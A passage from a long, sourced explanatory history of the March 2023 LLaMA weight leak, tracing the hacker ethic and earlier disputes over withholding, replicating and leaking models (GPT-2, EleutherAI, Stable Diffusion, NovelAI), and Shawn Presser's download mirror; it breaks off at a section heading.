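# The March 2023 LLaMA weight leak and the hacker case for freeing AI models

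## Background: model weights and the idea that information should be free

In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of LLaMA, Meta's language model, on the message board 4chan. Meta had offered the model only to approved researchers. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and the matching code can run and change the model without asking its developer. People had argued for decades over whether it is right to copy and share what its owner wants to withhold. Much of that argument comes from hackers in the older sense of the word, programmers who take systems apart to see how they work and then try to improve them.

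### Weights and who can get them

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes weights as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how much each aspect of the input counts. Nobody chooses them by hand. Training starts with more or less random numbers. A computer then works through an enormous amount of text, compares the model's prediction at each point with what actually came next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. The developer ends up with a file containing a very long list of numbers.

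Running a model requires more than its weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight if its developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer, a full description of the architecture and enough code to run it. The tokenizer cuts text into short pieces (tokens) and gives each a number. The architecture specifies which multiplications and additions the computer performs and in what order, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. These calculations produce a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

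A model's weights are scarcer than its architecture or code. Developers often describe the architecture in a paper, and a competent programmer can rewrite the code, but the weights come only from a training run, which costs millions of dollars for a large model. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, since seven billion of them at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick.

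Fine-tuning alters a model by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each step calculates how much the weights contributed to the error, so it requires access to them. A company can fine-tune a model on a customer's behalf, but then it sees the examples and may refuse them. Somebody who has the weights file can fine-tune the model without anyone's agreement, whether to teach it Icelandic or to train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

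The developer also cannot stop this later. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a company hosting a model on its own machines can monitor use, limit its rate, cut off an abuser, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. The company loses all of these powers over a copy once someone downloads it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise lists the inability to rescind access among the distinguishing properties of downloadable weights. The developer cannot disable a downloaded file remotely, and deleting one copy does not affect the others. The same lack of control brings some of the benefits, since people can use a downloaded model in private, adapt it to languages that companies neglect, audit it and repeat one another's experiments without a company interfering.

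How much of this an outsider can do depends on the form of access.

| Form of access | Who has the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use through a company's servers | The company alone; users send text and get text back | OpenAI's ChatGPT |
| Gated release | Applicants whom the developer approves, under a licence | Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them, with the developer's consent | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025 |
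| Replication | The people who train a new model to match a withheld one, whose own weights stay where they are | The volunteer group EleutherAI's effort, from 2020, to match OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Leak | Anyone who downloads them, without the developer's consent | LLaMA in March 2023 |

Even a gated release gives up most of the technical control. Once an approved researcher has the file, only the licence and the researcher's good faith keep it from spreading. The term "open-weight" covers only the weights, so a developer can publish them and keep the training data secret.

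### The hacker ethic

The journalist Steven Levy (1984), in *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution*, wrote down a code that he had found among programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around 1960. It has six tenets:

1. Access to computers, and to anything that might teach you how the world works, "should be unlimited and total".
2. "All information should be free."
3. Mistrust authority and promote decentralization.
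4. Judge hackers by their hacking, and ignore degrees, age, race and position.
5. A programmer can make art, and beautiful things, with a computer.
6. "Computers can change your life for the better."

The programmers themselves had issued no manifesto. Levy describes the precepts as "silently agreed upon", and the reasons behind the second tenet were mostly practical. The TX-0, the computer the group used, came with almost no software, so its users wrote their own tools and left them on paper tape in a drawer by the console. Anyone could take a tape, use the program and improve it, so nobody had to write a program that someone else had already written. Levy also argues by analogy that since a computer works only when information flows freely through it, any other system would benefit from the same free flow, but this argument is much weaker than the practical reasons.

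Programmers gave up little money by sharing their work this way. At a conference later that year, Levy pointed out that the MIT hackers could not have sold their early computer game Spacewar, because only about fifty of the computers that ran it ever existed. The same ethic also led some hackers to take MIT's property. When the model railway club to which many of them belonged ran short of relays or diodes, a few members waited until dark and took them from wherever MIT kept them. Levy writes that they were scrupulously honest in other matters but did not think of this as stealing, which he calls "a willful blindness".

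### Half of a remark

Levy's book prompted the conference, which brought some 125 programmers to a former army camp near San Francisco in November 1984. Levy chaired a morning discussion of the ethic, and the writer Stewart Brand, one of the organisers, published the transcript the following spring as *How the Information Economy Is Being Created and Shaped* (Brand, 1985). Much of the talk was about how programmers could share their work and still make a living. Bob Wallace let anyone copy his word processor, PC-WRITE, and asked people who kept using it to register for $75; about 1,700 had done so. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, then complained about companies that decide a product won't sell but still refuse to let its engineer take it elsewhere. "That's a hiding of information, and that is wrong," he said.

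Brand answered that he saw a paradox. He said that "information wants to be expensive, because it's so valuable", and that the right fact at the right moment can change someone's life. But he also said that "information wants to be free, because the cost of getting it out" keeps falling. Wozniak replied, "Information should be free but your time should not."

When Brand said that information "wants" to be free, he was describing one of two competing pressures, and he did not say which should win. Wozniak said that information "should" be free, which is a moral judgement, but he limited it because people spend working hours producing information.

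In *“Hackers” and “Information Wants to Be Free”*, an essay for the book's thirtieth anniversary, Levy (2014) recalls that Brand's famous phrase does not appear in *Hackers*. He says that Brand was playing on the second tenet, and that people most often quote only the half about being free. Siklos (2009), in *Information wants to be free … and expensive*, heard the phrase almost daily in the media and technology business as a justification for copying other people's work. Brand told Siklos that people often misread it, and that the tension between free and expensive never settles because the technology keeps changing.

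Cut down like this, the slogan runs together a prediction, a claim about price and a moral claim, and they need different evidence.

The prediction is that copies will spread. Andrew Fluegelman, another programmer who let people copy his software, told the 1984 conference that he had never had a hope of devising copy protection that "some kid in San Diego" would not break on the first night. *Information Wants to be Free* (Clarke, 2000), a history of the slogan, reprints an 1813 passage in which Thomas Jefferson stated a condition for this spread. A man can keep an idea to himself for as long as he likes, but once he divulges it, everybody has it and "the receiver cannot dispossess himself of it". Both parts of this apply to weights. They are easy to copy, but somebody has to let the first copy off the company's servers before they can spread.

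As a claim about price, the slogan means that information will or should cost nothing. Clarke regards this as a corruption of the original. It is also the reading most directly contradicted by the half of Brand's statement that the slogan omits. In a 1987 book, Brand repeated that information had become "too cheap to meter" to distribute but could still be "immeasurably valuable to the recipient". Model weights are an extreme case of this, since they are very expensive to produce and almost free to copy.

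Richard Stallman, the MIT programmer who founded the free software movement, made a moral case for access to information in about 1990. Clarke quotes him as writing that "all generally useful information should be free". Stallman explained that he meant the freedom to copy information and adapt it to one's own uses, whatever its price. He argued that redistributing useful information makes humanity wealthier, no matter who distributes it and who receives it. He did not count confidential information about individuals as generally useful.

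These ideas are distinct, though easy to confuse. The fact that a file will spread does not show that anyone was right to spread it, and a person can believe everyone should have access to a program and still expect them to pay for it.

### A duty to copy

Wallace and Fluegelman gave away programs they had written themselves, whereas the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz asked people to give away work that legally belonged to others. He did so in a text he posted online in July 2008, according to WBUR's *Aaron Swartz And The Open Access Movement* (2013), a radio programme broadcast the week after his death.

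In the *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto* (2008), Swartz complains that a handful of corporations are digitizing the world's scientific and cultural heritage and locking it up. The open access movement persuades scientists to publish where anyone can read their work, but he argues that this can at best free future work and leaves everything already published locked up. Students, librarians and scientists do have access, which Swartz calls a privilege they cannot morally keep to themselves: "You have a duty to share it with the world." He rejects the charge of theft on the grounds that sharing knowledge is nothing like plundering a ship. He answers the objection that sharing is illegal by saying that the companies have bought the politicians who write the law. He argues that "there is no justice in following unjust laws" and places the copying in the tradition of civil disobedience.

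He then urges some actions that are legal, such as adding out-of-copyright works to an archive, and others that are plainly illegal, such as downloading scientific journals and uploading them to file-sharing networks. He also wants people to "buy secret databases and put them on the Web", so his programme goes beyond published work.

Levy's tenet is that information should be free, but it doesn't specify who should free it. Swartz argued that anyone with access should. His argument depends heavily on the premise that the restricted material is a common heritage that private firms have closed off. That premise is easy to accept for old journal articles, but people dispute it for model weights, which a company makes itself, though out of other people's writing.

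Others applied the idea beyond journals. Levy notes that Chelsea Manning, the US soldier who leaked a huge number of government documents, used Brand's phrase in an online chat to explain the leak. In *From Internet Farming to Weapons of the Geek*, the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman describes a surge of direct action and civil disobedience among hackers, often tied to leaks.

### Limits and quarrels

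Hackers had also set limits of their own. Germany's Chaos Computer Club publishes Levy's tenets, including the one on free information, with two additions from the 1980s. The additions, in the club's *Hacker Ethics*, are not to litter other people's data and to "make public data available, protect private data". The club says they came out of intense discussions after people from the hacker scene offered their skills to the KGB, the Soviet secret service. DW's *Germany's Nice Hackers* (2008) reports that associates of the club had sold the KGB stolen data, and quotes the club's spokeswoman, Constanze Kurz, calling the affair "an absolute transgression". The club presents its rules as guidelines for discussion, and they do not obviously settle whether model weights should be free, since weights are neither a private person's data nor a public body's.

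The programmers of 1984 had not agreed either. Mark Miller told Levy he resented the book's suggestion that hackers as a group opposed intellectual property, which he had always thought was a good idea. Brian Harvey argued against owning software at all, because even a program that was 90 percent his own work rested on many other people's earlier work. Robert Woodhead gave away his programming tools but let nobody alter his finished games. Wozniak wanted companies to show their source code (the human-readable text of a program) to curious hackers to learn from and extend, but "not to copy, not to sell". Under that rule, a person could study a withheld model but would have no right to post it.

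Coleman and Golub (2008), in *Hacker Practice*, distinguish three overlapping moral traditions among hackers, and a single hacker may move between them. The first centres on privacy through encryption. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann heard that the US Senate was considering a bill to ban cryptography, and he rushed to release a free encryption program, hoping it would become too popular to outlaw. A friend posted it on an online discussion group, and the FBI investigated Zimmermann for years before the government dropped the matter. The programmers who followed his example liked to say that "a widely dispersed system can't be shut down". The second tradition is free software, which works within the law. Stallman kept the copyright in his code and used it to require everyone who passed the code on to keep it free. The third is the hacker underground, whose members work in secret and break rules for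 pleasure. They value getting past security, and many of them do not claim that this makes the world better.

In *Coding Freedom* (2013), based on fieldwork among free software developers that began in San Francisco in 2000, Coleman concluded that the hacker ethic is "a composite of distinct yet connected moral genres". Developers also disagreed about who counts as a hacker. When Coleman told three of them over dinner about a speech by Kevin Mitnick, who had gone to prison for breaking into computer systems, one objected that Mitnick was only a "cracker", not a hacker. Another developer told her in an interview that this distinction was a whitewash, since hackers and crackers often use the same techniques.

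So an appeal to "the hacker ethic" does not settle what to do when a company withholds a model. Zimmermann's example suggests releasing it before anyone can forbid it, though the program he released was his own. The underground would try to break in and take it. Stallman had faced a similar restriction with Unix, an operating system whose licence fees many people could not afford. He set out to write a free system that did the same job, and took nothing from Unix's owners. The equivalent for a language model is to train a new model that does the same job.

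## 2019 to 2022: the first attempts to free withheld models

Programmers tried this with a language model in 2019, after OpenAI withheld one called GPT-2.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

OpenAI, then a small laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights and had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. Given the opening of a news story, it could continue coherently for a page or more, although it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would release only a much smaller version. The company withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training data because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or produce spam.

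OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that few organisations would have such a model at first, giving people time to discuss the consequences.

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes researchers as split over whether withholding the full model was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that a respected laboratory withholding a model on its own endangered the field's practice of publishing models. Google had released its language model BERT in full less than six months earlier. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to an open letter asking for the weights, disputes the common assumption that access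 to AI is good in itself.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. The February version had 124 million weights, and versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, while selected partners studied the full model in private. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but knew of no public release at full size.

OpenAI published the full weights in November. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version with 774 million weights, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. The company also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That was weak evidence that the full model was safe, since most people had only had access to the smaller versions, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.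 Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had shown that fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 could produce propaganda for white supremacists and jihadists.

### Two students rebuild it

In August, *OpenGPT-2*, by Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues, published the weights of a full-size replication of GPT-2, so anyone could already download a rebuilt version by November. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models before.

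OpenAI had said its training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up. The students gathered links in the same way, extracted the text, removed near-duplicates and discarded short documents. For the training code, they adapted Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and kept most of its settings. They tried several times to get the missing details from OpenAI but failed. Google provided the computing, which they valued at about $50,000, through a programme for researchers.

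Their model's perplexity was similar to the original's on most of the texts they tested. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy of withholding GPT-2's weights worked only if the model was hard to reproduce. Two novices had reproduced it, so many other people could too. They added that language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so a release would help people defend against it.

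The replication shows that withholding GPT-2 could not stop anyone with $50,000 and some patience from training their own version. Publishing the weights could still have made a difference, because a spammer who would never have trained a model could now download one for free. The students also didn't refute OpenAI, which had only hoped for a delay and got about six months. The cost of training a model of that class has since fallen to around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

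### Connor Leahy argues both sides

Two months before the Brown students, Connor Leahy thought he had replicated GPT-2. Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his free time, announced on 6 June 2019 that he had trained his own model with 1.5 billion weights. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimates that it took him 200 hours and €600 to €800. Google lent him the expensive part, a cluster of its AI chips, which he used for about a week. Whenever he ran short of computing power, he told the lending programme's staff, who usually gave him what he asked for. He planned to release the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

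Leahy set out his case for release the same day in a much longer essay, *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*. He saw language models as only the latest tool for spreading falsehoods online, and thought this one might push people to deal with the underlying problem. He distrusted automatic detectors because he thought relying on them meant "only moving our trust from our own faculties to those of the machine". He asked readers to prove him wrong, and he read every reply.

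On 13 June Leahy announced in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would keep the weights to himself. Three OpenAI researchers had spent an hour telling him more about the possible dangers, but he still wasn't convinced. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, then persuaded him with a different argument. Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2, but he now thought that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that researchers needed to agree on safety norms before then. Researchers were already racing to publish first, and he thought that if they ridiculed or overrode anyone who delayed a release, everyone would cut precautions to keep up. They should therefore respect a colleague's safety concerns even when those turned out to be wrong.

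Leahy's two essays make largely separate arguments. The first is about what would happen if he released this model, and the second is about the habit he would help establish by doing so. A person can believe GPT-2 was harmless and still accept the second argument. Its weakness is that any developer could veto a release by citing safety, even if the real reason is commercial.

Leahy had also learned that his model was poor. He published corrected perplexity scores (lower is better) in *Addendum* the same day as the second essay.

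| Test | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He had let his test data mix with his training data, used measures whose mathematics he didn't understand, and taken his published samples from a half-trained version. Still, he thought the faults were easy to fix and that somebody could save a lot of computing by starting from his weights.

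Forum readers disagreed about the value of Leahy's restraint. One argued that he gave up nothing, since the model was too weak to matter, and that important people had won him over by treating him with respect. Another replied that a friendly hour with OpenAI had not changed his mind. Leahy himself called the decision "mostly symbolic" and said that learning of his failure had, if anything, tempted him to publish. He wanted cooperation to be the default before anyone succeeded. A third reader thought he should have written to OpenAI privately instead of issuing an ultimatum in public, but Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy if Leahy hadn't gone public.

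The reader who had started the discussion praised Leahy for avoiding what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can release something alone, the person most optimistic about the result effectively decides for everyone. Leahy's restraint could not prevent this. Several groups had replicated GPT-2 by August and kept quiet, but the Brown students made the weights public.

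### EleutherAI and GPT-3

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, and let customers use it only through its own servers. Leahy, stuck at home in the pandemic, suggested half in jest on the programmer Shawn Presser's chat server that people there build such a model themselves. Somebody replied, "this but unironically". Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded a group that July. They first called it LibreAI, then renamed it EleutherAI after the Greek word for liberty, according to the group's history of its first year. In an interview for the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, Leahy described the founders as "bored hackers". The newsletter The Batch adapted Brand's slogan for the title of its report on them, *Language Models Want to Be Free*.

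For this replication, EleutherAI's members wrote their own training code and assembled the Pile, 800 gigabytes of text that included Books3, a collection of pirated books. They trained their models on chips that Google and later the cloud company CoreWeave let them use. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes most of the early members as software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The group released GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion weights, in March 2021, after the files had been on members' hard drives for months. GPT-J followed that June with 6 billion, and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022 with 20 billion. Each was the largest public English model of its type when it came out, and GPT-J performed about as well as the GPT-3 version closest to it in size.

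EleutherAI gave its reasons in a post called *Why Release a Large Language Model?* It argued that some safety research, especially the study of what happens inside a model, requires the weights, and that researchers without much money had no other way to get them. GPT-3 had not caused a catastrophe, so models of that size seemed safe enough to study. EleutherAI also argued that withholding them would achieve little, since OpenAI had done more than 99 percent of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. If volunteers with borrowed computers could build one, just about anyone could. Finally, EleutherAI compared language models to Photoshop, since people had learned to live with doctored photographs without banning the software.

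The volunteers' results did not fully support the claim about them. After two years of work and large donations of computing, their biggest model was about a ninth of the size of GPT-3. Richer organisations caught up in 2022, when the BigScience collaboration released BLOOM and Meta gave approved researchers its OPT-175B. EleutherAI also assumed that the most dangerous 1 percent of actors would do more than 99 percent of the damage, and that nobody could keep the technology from them. It gave no evidence for that split. Spam and harassment, for instance, come from many people with small budgets, and withholding the weights might well hinder them.

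The post also did not directly answer the argument that had stopped Leahy in 2019, that researchers should respect a developer's safety concerns even when these are mistaken. Under that rule, a group should not rebuild a withheld model in order to publish it. EleutherAI came closest to a reply when it wrote that the scare around language models had many hallmarks of "security theatre", because a company loses little by selling access through its servers and calling this a contribution to safety. The rule would not apply to a concern that was only a pretext, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a concern is sincere.

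EleutherAI did not accept Levy's second tenet, that all information should be free. It would not have released a model with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what one might do. Leahy told the Open Source Initiative that he strongly disagreed with people who wanted everything public, and that some of the consequences of the group's work "may not have been a good idea".

### Stable Diffusion and NovelAI

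The same argument happened much faster with image generators. According to ActuIA, the London start-up Stability AI announced on 10 August 2022 that it would give about 1,000 researchers Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. The terms of this gated release, which survive in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (2022), a record of changes to the project's files, forbade recipients to pass on the weights without consent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August, records that the model reportedly leaked on 4chan, where users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it.

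Stability AI released the weights to everyone on 22 August. Its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a licence that permitted commercial use and made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. The software included a filter for unwanted images, but people running their own copies could disable it. Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the crucial difference from OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, was that "they released the whole thing". The leak did Stability AI little harm because it came only five days before a release that the company had already promised.

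NovelAI, a storytelling service owned by the company Anlatan, launched an image generator on 3 October 2022, according to Nieman Lab. It had built the generator by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on anime-style illustrations, and it kept the weights on its own servers. Within days intruders broke into the company's code repositories, and the model and much of the source code spread online. This was the clearest leak of all the cases from these years, because the files were NovelAI's own and it had never meant to share them.

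Anlatan sent takedown notices, which are demands under US copyright law to remove material from a website. In one, it told the code-hosting site GitHub that a user's pages existed "to aid and abet software piracy" and that it had caught the same user before. The leaked weights may also have survived in altered form. In *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one user alleged that the publisher of an image model called Anything v3 had confessed to copyright infringement. Another replied that NovelAI had itself stolen art to train its model, and asked whether that was piracy too. If so, the artists had a grievance against NovelAI, but it is hard to see how this entitled anyone else to the company's files.

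### What a hobbyist could run at the end of 2022

Stable Diffusion needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics card memory, which many gaming computers had. People with one could make pictures at home in seconds, without paying anyone or asking permission.

Language models were harder to run. The full GPT-2 was small enough to fine-tune using only Google Colab, a service that lends computers through a web browser. *Talking to Myself or How I Trained GPT2-1.5b for Rubber Ducking* describes doing this with personal Facebook chats. At two bytes per weight, GPT-J took up 12 gigabytes and fitted on an expensive gaming card. GPT-NeoX-20B took up 40 gigabytes, while the largest consumer cards held 24. It just fitted on those cards when each weight was stored in a single byte, but BLOOM, at about 350 gigabytes, needed a rack of data-centre hardware either way.

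GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B were also base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. A hobbyist who asked one a question might get a list of more questions back. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which answered questions, but people could use it only by sending their text to OpenAI.

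## February and March 2023: how LLaMA was released, leaked and copied

About six weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told Mark Zuckerberg in a lunch queue that the company should match OpenAI's technology. Meta had put its own model for scientific writing, Galactica, online two weeks before ChatGPT but shut it down after three days. LeCun's researchers in Paris had another language model almost ready and wanted to release it openly. The New York Times (2023), citing people who knew about these discussions, reports that Meta's legal and policy teams resisted because they feared that people would misuse the model and the company would be blamed. In late January Zuckerberg decided to release a project quickly. On 24 February Meta announced the model as LLaMA, short for Large Language Model Meta AI, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them.

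### A small model with a long training

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) listed four base models, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta trained the two smaller ones on a trillion tokens (short pieces of text) each and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion each. The much larger GPT-3 had learned from only 300 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

In *LLaMA*, the paper that describes the model, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) explain this choice by the computation needed to run a model after training. Other researchers had found in 2022 that, for a fixed amount of training computation, a smaller model trained on more text beats a larger one trained on less. They recommended about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion weights, or 20 tokens per weight. Touvron and colleagues objected that this counts only the computation used in training. LLaMA uses all its weights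 for every token it produces, so a smaller version needs less computation each time it runs. That can justify training a small model for far longer than the 2022 rule recommends, and their smallest model was still improving after a trillion tokens.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per weight | Size at two bytes per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 350 GB |
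| LLaMA 7B | 6.7 | 1,000 | 149 | 13 GB |
| LLaMA 13B | 13.0 | 1,000 | 77 | 26 GB |
| LLaMA 33B | 32.5 | 1,400 | 43 | 65 GB |
| LLaMA 65B | 65.2 | 1,400 | 21 | 130 GB |

The largest LLaMA model stayed close to the 2022 rule, but Meta went far beyond it with the small models, the ones a hobbyist might hope to run.

LLaMA's 13B model outperformed GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of the weights, and this result drew the most attention. Touvron and colleagues had scores for both models on seven tests of common-sense reasoning, and the 13B model scored higher on five. It was far ahead on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (78.1 percent against 60.5), but on most of the others the two were within three points. It also did slightly better on reading comprehension questions from Chinese school exams. GPT-3's scores came from OpenAI's 2020 paper, so Meta had caught up with a model nearly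 three years old, and ChatGPT was already better than that. LLaMA was also weak at arithmetic. The 13B model solved 17.8 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, and the 65B model solved 50.9 percent.

Even so, LLaMA offered a combination of quality and small size that no earlier download had. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B were small enough for a determined amateur to run but not very good, and BLOOM was too big for almost anyone's computer. Touvron and colleagues judged that none of the existing open models could compete with the best from Google and its sister company DeepMind. They reported that their 65B model could, and that their 13B model ran on a single data-centre graphics chip.

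Meta had trained all of them on text that outsiders could also get. About 82 percent of it came from two collections of web pages, and the rest included Wikipedia, computer code, scientific papers and books. The books included Books3, the pirated collection that EleutherAI had put in the Pile, so some of the "publicly available" text was used without its writers' consent. Shawn Presser, the programmer on whose chat server EleutherAI began, had assembled Books3. He says so in an interview with The Verge, whose transcript he posted under his user name, shawwn (2023). He was also distributing LLaMA within ten days of its announcement.

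Even with the training text, the model was expensive to rebuild. Training the 65B version took 2,048 graphics chips about 21 days, or roughly a million chip-hours. Presser put the price of renting such a chip at $2 an hour, so that one run would have cost about $2 million, not counting salaries, failed experiments or the other three sizes.

### The gate

Meta published the code for running LLaMA under an open-source licence and described the architecture in the paper. It held back only the weights, which it licensed for noncommercial research. Meta said it would decide case by case whether to give them to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories. A company's researchers could therefore apply to study LLaMA, but the company could not sell a product built on it.

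Meta said it was sharing the model because few researchers could afford to train or run a large one, which held back work on known faults such as bias, toxic output and made-up facts. It said briefly that it was restricting access "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", but it still described the move as "publicly releasing" LLaMA. Marginal Revolution's *New Facebook/Meta LLMs* (2023) reproduced a Twitter post in which Guillaume Lample, one of the lead researchers, wrote that the weights were "open and available". Lample's link led to an application form rather than a download.

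After applicants filled in the form, according to the instructions on Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA, Meta would email each approved applicant a signed link, which is a web address containing a code that authorizes the server to send the files. The applicant then pasted the link into a short download script, also supplied by Meta, and ran it, but the link turned out to work for anyone who had it.

The New York Times reports that Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 researchers outside the company. Meta (2023) reported more than 100,000 requests for access by July. Meta had earlier restricted access in a similar way to OPT-175B, a large but weaker model. Meta (2022) reported receiving more than 4,500 requests for that model in under three months and granting access to 668 institutions and individuals.

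Restricting access this way becomes less reliable as the number of recipients grows, because one leak is enough to make the files public. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently had a one in a thousand chance of leaking them. With 668 recipients, the chance that nobody leaked would be 0.999 to the power of 668, or about 51 percent. With 4,000, it would be about 2 percent. Real applicants would not all be equally likely to leak, and Meta may have approved some of the 4,000 only after the leak, but even with careful vetting, it would have been hard to keep a file secret among so many people.

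### The torrent

LLaMA leaked six days after its release. A user called "llamanon" posted it on 4chan's technology board, in a long-running thread where people tried out chatbots for role-play, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*. The post linked to a torrent, a way of sharing files in which everyone who downloads them also passes pieces on to others. There is no central copy for a company to remove, so the files stay available as long as somebody keeps sharing them.

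Somebody then advertised the torrent on Meta's own GitHub page by opening a pull request, which is a change that any user can propose to a project's files and that everyone can read while the owner decides whether to accept it. The person proposed adding the torrent to Meta's instructions, next to the application form, to "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". It was a joke about the application process, but it also showed people where to find the torrent, whether or not Meta accepted the change. Later in March, Simon Willison told readers of his guide to using the model, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, that they could apply to Facebook or get the files through "this cheeky pull request".

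Reports give different dates for the leak. Analytics India Magazine puts the 4chan post at about 9:45 pm Indian time on Thursday, 2 March, which was 11:15 am in New York. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* date the leak to Friday, 3 March. The two outlets probably dated it from the day it spread beyond 4chan, since the GitHub proposal appeared on 3 March. Time zones don't fully explain the difference, because when the post went up it was already Friday in China and Japan but still Thursday in Europe and America, where most of the reporting came from.

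The earlier date seems right for the original post, because only Analytics India Magazine gives an hour. However, the magazine is not wholly reliable. It also wrote that even the smallest LLaMA beat GPT-3, but that model did so on only two of the seven common-sense tests. OODA Loop dates the leak to late February, almost certainly confusing it with Meta's announcement.

Accounts of which models leaked first are easier to reconcile. Analytics India Magazine mentions only the smallest and largest models in the first post, but the torrent circulating by 4 March contained all four. Some reports list a 30B model and others a 33B one, but these are the same model. It has 32.5 billion weights, and Meta labels it 30B in its files.

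### Presser's shortcut

Presser started downloading the torrent that weekend and found that it would take more than 16 hours. He didn't want to wait, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One was Meta's download script, in which whoever made the torrent had left their own signed link. The link still worked, and Presser downloaded the files from Meta's servers at up to 220 megabytes a second, about twenty times as fast as the torrent.

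Presser turned this into a program that anyone could run, put it on GitHub and announced it on Twitter. For a short while, people who had never applied to Meta could download LLaMA directly from Meta using another person's permission. The early notes in *llama-dl*, which Presser published as shawwn, record a complete download in 19 minutes. He admitted there that using a private link meant for someone else might be illegal, but he doubted that Facebook would go after people over a model it advertised as open source. He also wanted individual hackers to have the same tools as professional researchers.

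Meta closed the link within about two hours. Presser noted this at 2:43 a.m. Chicago time on Sunday 5 March, more than two and a half days after the 4chan post. Meta may not have noticed earlier that the torrent contained the link, or may not have thought it mattered while few people knew about it.

Presser was at a party with friends when he heard. At first he took it as the end of the matter, and told someone on Twitter that he had expected it and was glad to have helped a few people. Then he thought of a way round it. Storage companies usually charge for each gigabyte that people download, which makes very large files expensive to share. Presser had run into this problem when he tried to distribute a version of GPT-2 that played chess. Cloudflare had since launched R2, a storage service that charged nothing for downloads. He went down to his basement, copied the files to R2 and changed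 his program to fetch them from there. It was ready at 3:58, 75 minutes after he had noted the closure.

The mirror was slower than Meta's servers but faster than the torrent. Presser reported that a full download took 98 minutes, compared with about six hours for the torrent at the time. He assumed that thousands of people used the mirror, but the only figure he gave was for his announcement, which more than 140,000 people had seen. Nobody has a count of the copies. The torrent would have spread LLaMA without him, but he made it quicker to get and easier for newcomers, who could run one command instead of using special torrent software.

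### What was in the files

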